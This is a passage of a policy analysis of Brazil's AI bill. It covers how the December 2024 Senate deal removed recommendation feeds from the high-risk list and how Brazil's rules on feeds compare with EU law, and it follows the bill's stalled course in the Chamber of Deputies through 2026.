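Costa gave the clearest explanation. He regretted the removal of the rule on social networks and the lack of guaranteed human review when software decides whom to hire or dismiss. But he called the text the best that senators could present at that moment. He most wanted to protect the bill's copyright rules, which required AI developers to pay for the creative work they used. He said it would be "very good" if there were no separate votes, because that would leave those rules intact.

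The bill's copyright rules were at risk. Six floor amendments sought to change or remove them, and according to the Senado Federal, the PL requested a separate vote on one of these, Amendment 229. Rogério had already said in committee that he agreed with protecting authors but wanted to do it through copyright law, and that he expected the Senate to return to the question on the floor. The opposition could have forced a vote on copyright if government senators had forced one on social-media feeds.

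The copyright provisions also had more visible supporters than the rule on feeds. In committee, Randolfe had read out the names of dozens of artists who backed Gomes's report, including Gilberto Gil, Caetano Veloso, Chico Buarque and Fernanda Torres. Artists also attended the floor vote. Costa reminded conservative colleagues that the rules would also benefit gospel and *sertanejo* (Brazilian country) musicians, many of whom had ties to conservative senators.

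The government wanted the bill passed before the end of the year too. Chico Rodrigues, of the allied party PSB, told the committee on 5 December that Lula's government needed to deliver the bill that day. He credited Alexandre Padilha, the minister responsible for relations with Congress, with coordinating the effort. Government senators could also hope that the Chamber would restore the deleted rules.

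After the vote, two PL senators confirmed the other side of the exchange. Izalci Lucas, who had filed one of the three deletion amendments, said that removing several points from the bill had made the agreement possible. Gomes thanked Rogério for leading the negotiations on the party's behalf. He also thanked Padilha, finance minister Fernando Haddad, and João Brant, the digital policy secretary who had argued for information integrity.

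## What the deletions changed, and the bill's course since 2025

Large video platforms use software to pick the next clip and keep people watching. That software would probably have been a high-risk system under the text Gomes read on 28 November 2024. It was not high-risk under the text the Senate passed on 10 December, and regulators would have struggled to classify it as such.

### A video platform under the two texts

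The platform could have contested its high-risk status even under the 28 November text. Gomes's report containing that text, *Complementação de Voto*, narrowed the June rule so that a feed built to maximise viewing time counted as high-risk only if it could pose "relevant risks" to freedom of expression, access to information or other fundamental rights. The text also exempted AI that did not influence an outcome, but a system that chooses what millions of people watch could hardly qualify. The platform would instead have disputed the risks, and it could have petitioned the regulator to be left off the high-risk list.

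If it lost, it would have had the duties of both a developer and a user of high-risk AI, since it builds and runs the software. It would have had to complete an impact assessment before launch, keep it up to date, and publish its conclusions, except for trade secrets. It would also have had to check for and correct discriminatory results, such as the software consistently showing videos by Black creators to fewer people.

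A viewer could have asked why a platform recommended a video, and a creator could have asked why their videos had stopped appearing, because the bill protected anyone a system affected "directly or indirectly". The platform would have had to answer for free and in plain language. Viewers and creators could also have contested a recommendation and asked for a review. But the right to a human review covered only "decisions", and the bill did not say whether ranking a video was one. Companies could also replace human oversight with other measures where it was impossible or took disproportionate effort. A platform making millions of recommendations a day would surely have relied on that exception.

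| | Text of 28 November | Text of 10 December |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Required, with public conclusions | Only if the regulator orders one |
| Records, testing and bias controls for high-risk systems | Required | Not required |
| Explanation of a recommendation | Users could demand one | No right under the bill |
| Contesting a recommendation | Users could ask for a review | No right under the bill |
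| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Required | Required |
| Correcting unlawful discrimination | Required | Required |
| Reporting serious incidents | Required | Required |

The general duties in the last three rows apply whatever a system's risk level. Zanatta and Rielli (2024) compared the two texts for Data Privacy Brasil in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* and found that the chapter on people's rights did not change in the final week. The platform would still have had to keep its system secure and avoid the banned uses, such as exploiting people's vulnerabilities to push them into harmful behaviour. If a user sued and the system's workings made harm too costly to prove, the judge would have had to shift the burden of proof to the company.

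Of these, only the duty to report serious security incidents mentions information integrity. Those incidents include grave violations of information integrity and the democratic process, a description that would fit an attack that hijacked a feed just before an election much better than the everyday effects of ranking. Brazil's 2018 data protection law also still lets users request a review of fully automated decisions that affect their interests, but they would have to show that a recommendation was such a decision.

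Gomes deleted all of article 31 rather than only the disputed words, so the change affected more than speech. The article required developers of generative AI to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before a commercial release, including risks to fundamental rights, the environment and information integrity, and to show regulators proof on request. The bill kept similar but more detailed duties for general-purpose and generative systems that posed a "systemic risk", so the deletion mainly affected generative systems below that level.

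### Whether regulators could put feeds back on the list

The SIA could still add new high-risk uses if they met at least one criterion, and ten of the eleven criteria in the November text survived. Several could apply to a video feed, including significant risks to mental health, harm to children's development, and a system too opaque to supervise. A regulator worried about compulsive viewing by teenagers could have argued that a feed was high-risk without judging whether any video was true.

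Article 77 was an obstacle because it required a specific law for rules on the circulation of online content that could affect free expression. The SIA could argue that a duty to study a feed's effects on mental health does not regulate the circulation of content. The platform would probably have the better argument, because reducing those effects would usually mean changing what people see, and a court that examined the article's origins would find that senators had added it in the same deal that removed feeds from the list.

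The regulator had one narrower option under Article 12 of the November text, which let the coordinating authority reclassify an individual system, or order an impact assessment, after hearing the company. Gomes mentioned no change to this power when he listed his amendments on 5 December. Article 77 restricts "regulation", but an order to a single company is arguably enforcement. The authority for a video platform would most likely have been the ANPD, which covered sectors without a regulator of their own. Gomes kept the article that gave the ANPD this role, which Rogério's Amendment 153 would have deleted.

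In the *Complementação de Voto* he filed on 3 December, Gomes still refused to delete the information-integrity criterion. He wrote that the United Nations, UNESCO and the G20 had already developed the concept, and that algorithms shaping public debate should not unduly filter information. He also rejected the amendment that became article 77. Under the 3 December version, the SIA could have put feeds back on the list through an ordinary rule.

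By 5 December he had reversed himself on both points, and putting feeds back would probably take a new law.

### Why some critics still supported the bill

Reporters Without Borders blamed the deletions on technology companies and far-right parties. On 3 December, Data Privacy Brasil (2024) called the efforts to dilute the text "extremely worrying". Days later, after the committee vote, Zanatta and Rielli wrote that the organisation viewed the consensus "very positively" and wanted both chambers to pass the bill without further setbacks.

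They discussed the deletions under the heading of possible setbacks, but thought the bill still did a lot. It kept the risk tiers, impact assessments for other high-risk systems, the right to contest automated decisions, and payment for creators whose work trains AI. They were especially relieved that regulators could still add to the high-risk list, though they reported pressure, "possibly supported by the federal government", to weaken that power.

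Data Privacy Brasil also had a stake in the bill, since its co-director Bruno Bioni had contributed to the jurists' draft. This helps explain why the organisation worried more about losing the whole framework than one item on a list, though it doesn't make its judgement wrong.

The cuts mattered for feeds even though information integrity was still one of the law's foundations. A foundation does not oblige a platform to assess its feed or give a viewer the right to an explanation, and article 77 would push judges away from reading such requirements into the law. One critic of the deal was too hopeful about feeds in telling Brasil de Fato that the cuts watered down the text but might prove harmless because that foundation remained.

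Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) kept pressing for stronger rules in the Chamber, asking deputies in its proposals on the bill's risk categories to make the preliminary risk assessment compulsory again. It argued that this would not hold back innovation, since the bill already exempted research and testing before a product reached the market, and that smaller companies could follow a lighter procedure. A video platform would then have to assess the risk of its own feed before launch, but the bill's list of high-risk uses no longer mentioned feeds.

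### The comparison with European law

Rogério, Pontes and the industry witness Felipe França had all argued that rules on online content belonged in a separate law. EU legislators faced the same choice with their AI Act, which also sorts systems by risk. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed classing recommendation systems as high-risk when used by social media platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The final act, adopted in 2024, left these systems off its high-risk list.

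But the EU already had the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law that requires online platforms to explain the main criteria their recommendation systems use. The largest platforms must also assess every year whether their services, including these systems, endanger fundamental rights, elections, public debate or children, and must reduce the risks they find. They have to pay for independent audits and offer users at least one feed not based on profiling.

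European experience therefore supports the senators' view that the rules belonged in a separate law, but not their decision to delete them before Brazil had one. European negotiators could drop feeds from the AI Act and still have rules for them, whereas in Brazil article 77 reserved the subject for a specific law that Congress had failed to pass. *Brazil's AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump* (Martins, 2025) describes the obvious candidate, the Fake News Bill, as shelved in 2024.

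Companies had a better case that the Brazilian bill as a whole was stricter than the EU's AI Act. Martins cites an analysis by the research institute ITS Rio, which counted 56 obligations in the November text. More than half applied equally to the companies that develop, distribute and use AI, whereas most of the EU's obligations fall on developers alone. This was a reason to simplify the bill generally, but it has little bearing on whether the bill should cover feeds.

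### What other Brazilian rules require of feeds

Two measures have since filled part of the gap. The first was a Supreme Court ruling on 26 June 2025, which held that article 19 of the Marco Civil was partly unconstitutional because it gave too little protection to fundamental rights. Platforms can now be liable for many kinds of unlawful posts if they fail to act after a private notice, although defamation claims still require a court order.

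The Court went further where platforms are more involved in spreading material. It presumes they are liable for unlawful content in paid advertisements, in paid promotion, or spread by bot networks. They must also act against the mass circulation of certain grave material, such as child sexual abuse and incitement to terrorism or suicide. They are liable if they systemically fail to do so, but a single missed post does not establish such a failure.

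None of this requires a platform to explain its ordinary recommendations or assess how they affect people. A video platform now has a strong reason to stop its software from spreading terrorist propaganda, but it has no new duty if the software keeps a viewer watching lawful videos that grow more extreme, which is closer to the harm Gomes described in June 2024. The ruling is also more directly about content than the deleted rule was, because liability depends on whether particular material is unlawful.

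The second measure is the child-protection law that grew out of Bill 2628/2022, which Damares Alves had mentioned during the AI debate. In that bill, the Senate had been willing to regulate online services quite strictly. In a Senate committee report from November 2024, Arns (2024) described a version that required services to remove offensive content after being told that it violated children's rights, without waiting for a court order. Services with more than a million young users also had to report on their moderation every six months.

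When the bill returned to the Senate for its final vote in August 2025, it had 41 articles and provided for an autonomous authority to enforce them, according to Itabira Online. It required platforms to take "reasonable" measures to keep minors away from illegal or unsuitable content. Lula signed it in September 2025 as Law 15.211, and it took effect in 2026.

This law does regulate recommendation systems. It covers services aimed at minors or likely to attract them, including the big video platforms. Their parental controls must, by default, include settings to control personalised recommendations and turn them off. The default settings must also limit features that artificially prolong use, such as autoplay. The law also bans profiling minors to target them with advertising.

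Some of these protections are more practical for a 14-year-old than anything in the deleted rule, which would have given the family an explanation of the feed but no way to turn it off. Adults gain almost nothing from them. Neither the ruling nor the child-protection law requires a published assessment of how a feed affects rights or public debate, and neither gives an adult viewer or a creator the right to an explanation of a recommendation.

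If the AI bill passed, the child-protection law would also count as the kind of specific law that article 77 requires. Regulators could enforce that law's rules on feeds without relying on the SIA's power to extend the high-risk list.

### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate took more than three months to send the AI bill to the Chamber, where it arrived on 17 March 2025, according to Senado Federal's log. The Chamber set up a special committee with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro, of the Progressistas party, as rapporteur. The committee's work plan, *Plano de Trabalho* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025), scheduled hearings for June to September, after which Ribeiro would write his report and the committee would debate and vote on it.

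The hearings kept roughly to this timetable. Data Privacy Brasil's report on them counts 12 between 20 May and 30 September (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). The organisation also sent deputies its own proposals, with separate chapters on high-risk systems and impact assessments (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). The committee was still gathering views on 24 November, when it held a seminar in Fortaleza. Carneiro and Fernandes summarised the seminar for committee members in *Informação Técnica*.

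The bill came close to a floor vote in June 2026. *IA, maioridade penal e Banco Central estarão no centro da agenda* (Sobreira, 2026) listed it among the main items for the week beginning 8 June, but on 9 June the Chamber's Speaker, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. He explained that Ribeiro had not finished his report, other business was blocking the floor agenda, and the Chamber still had to talk to the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*).

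Motta wanted an agreement with the Senate because any changes by the deputies would send the bill back there. Senators could then reject the changes and keep their own version. If deputies restored any of the deleted rules, such as the one on feeds, they would need the Senate to accept what it had earlier removed.

Foreign pressure may also have played a part, though the evidence is thin. Martins reports that a Brazilian delegation, including senators and the committee's vice-chair, travelled to Washington in March 2024 and met US officials and executives from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Two senators from the delegation later filed dozens of amendments to weaken the bill, some identically worded. The trip was nine months before the deal, and Martins does not link it to the rule on feeds. She wrote in February 2025 that campaigners expected more pressure from companies now that Donald Trump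 was back in office, but none of Motta's reasons for the delay involved the United States.

The Chamber appears not to have voted by early December 2026, and the Senate's text is not yet law. Ribeiro's report was unfinished in June, and it was still unclear whether he would restore any of the deleted rules. The most direct way to do so would be to put the item on feeds back in the high-risk list. Deputies could also leave the list as it is and delete article 77, which would let the SIA decide whether feeds met one of the remaining criteria, such as harm to mental health.

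Any agreement Motta reaches may have to satisfy a different group of senators. Two-thirds of the Senate's seats were up for election in October 2026, including those of Gomes and Rogério, and the new terms begin in February 2027.
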